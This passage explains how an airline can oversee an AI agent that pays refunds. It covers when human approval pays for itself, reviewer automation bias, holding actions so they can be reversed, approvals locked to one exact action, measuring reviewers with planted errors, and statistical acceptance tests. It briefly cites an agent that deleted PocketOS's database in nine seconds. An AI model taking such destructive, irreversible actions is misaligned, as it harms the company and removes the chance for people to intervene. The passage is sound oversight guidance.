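Staff who take over a case look up the rule themselves, whereas staff who are asked to approve a payment see the agent's conclusion first. People tend to accept a conclusion they are shown, as many radiologists did with wrong suggestions about mammograms. Approving refunds is different from reading mammograms, but an airline has no reason to assume that its reviewers catch nearly every error.

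Whether approval is worth its cost depends on three things: the chance h that the action is wrong, the share d of wrong actions that the reviewer stops, and the loss L. A review that costs $8 pays for itself when

h × d × L > $8

If the error rate is 2% and the reviewer stops half the errors, L has to be above $800. If the reviewer stops only a fifth, L has to be above $2,000. On money alone, individual approval is clearly worth it for a $50,000 payment but not for a $320 refund.

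If an action can't be undone and could seriously harm someone, as with a decision to prosecute, money isn't the right measure, and a person should work through the evidence whatever the formula gives. For most other actions, making the action reversible is often better than adding a reviewer. The airline could hold each refund for a day, or keep deleted records for a month. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, a delay of even an hour would have given somebody a chance to stop it.

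The airline could sort the agent's actions like this:

- It reads bookings and policy pages without approval.
- It pays small refunds on its own if the quotation and booking checks pass, and staff review a random sample each week.
- Large payments, refusals that a traveller disputes, and anything that nobody can reverse wait for a person.

An approval should cover one exact action. If a reviewer approves $320 for one booking, the software should reject any other amount or booking, even if the agent gives a good reason for the change. The reviewer also needs the policy sentence and a link to its page on the same screen, because people skip slow checks.

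To measure d, the airline can add known errors to the review queue. If it adds 50 refunds based on an invented rule and reviewers approve 30, they have caught 20, so d is 0.4. The airline can use that value in the formula instead of a guess.

### Accepting or rejecting the system

The airline should test the agent together with its checks, because its losses depend on the error rate of the whole system. It can take a random sample of past requests, have staff decide the right outcome for each, and run the system on them with a dummy refund tool. The most important measure is the number of wrong actions that get past every check. The airline should also count the cases the system completes on its own, since a system could avoid all errors by passing every case to staff, which would save no time.

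Finding few errors in a small test is weak evidence that the error rate is low. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result. For example, if a test finds no errors in 300 trials, the true rate could still be about 1%.

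| Uncaught errors | Upper limit after 300 trials | Upper limit after 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 0.21% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.26% |

(Each limit is one-sided, at 95% confidence.)

For the $320 refund, the agent has to be right more than 97.6% of the time, so its error rate must be below 2.4%. If the airline checks 300 completed payments, it should accept the system if no more than two are wrong. However, a good system with a true error rate of 1% would pass this test only about 42% of the time. Checking 1,000 payments takes more staff time, but the airline could then allow up to 16 errors and be just as sure of the 2.4% limit, and the same system would pass about 97% of the time.

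These limits assume that the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Thirty requests, each reworded ten times, are closer to 30 trials than to 300. The airline must also keep the test cases separate from the ones it used to set its thresholds, or the result will look too good. A random sample will contain few rare situations, so failed uploads, missing pages and conflicting rules each need a separate test and error count.

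A pass applies only to the version the airline tested. If the developer updates the model, or the airline rewrites its policy pages or changes the prompt, the old figures may no longer hold. A smaller random check every month would show whether the error rate has changed, and the airline should decide in advance how many errors would make it switch off automatic payments.
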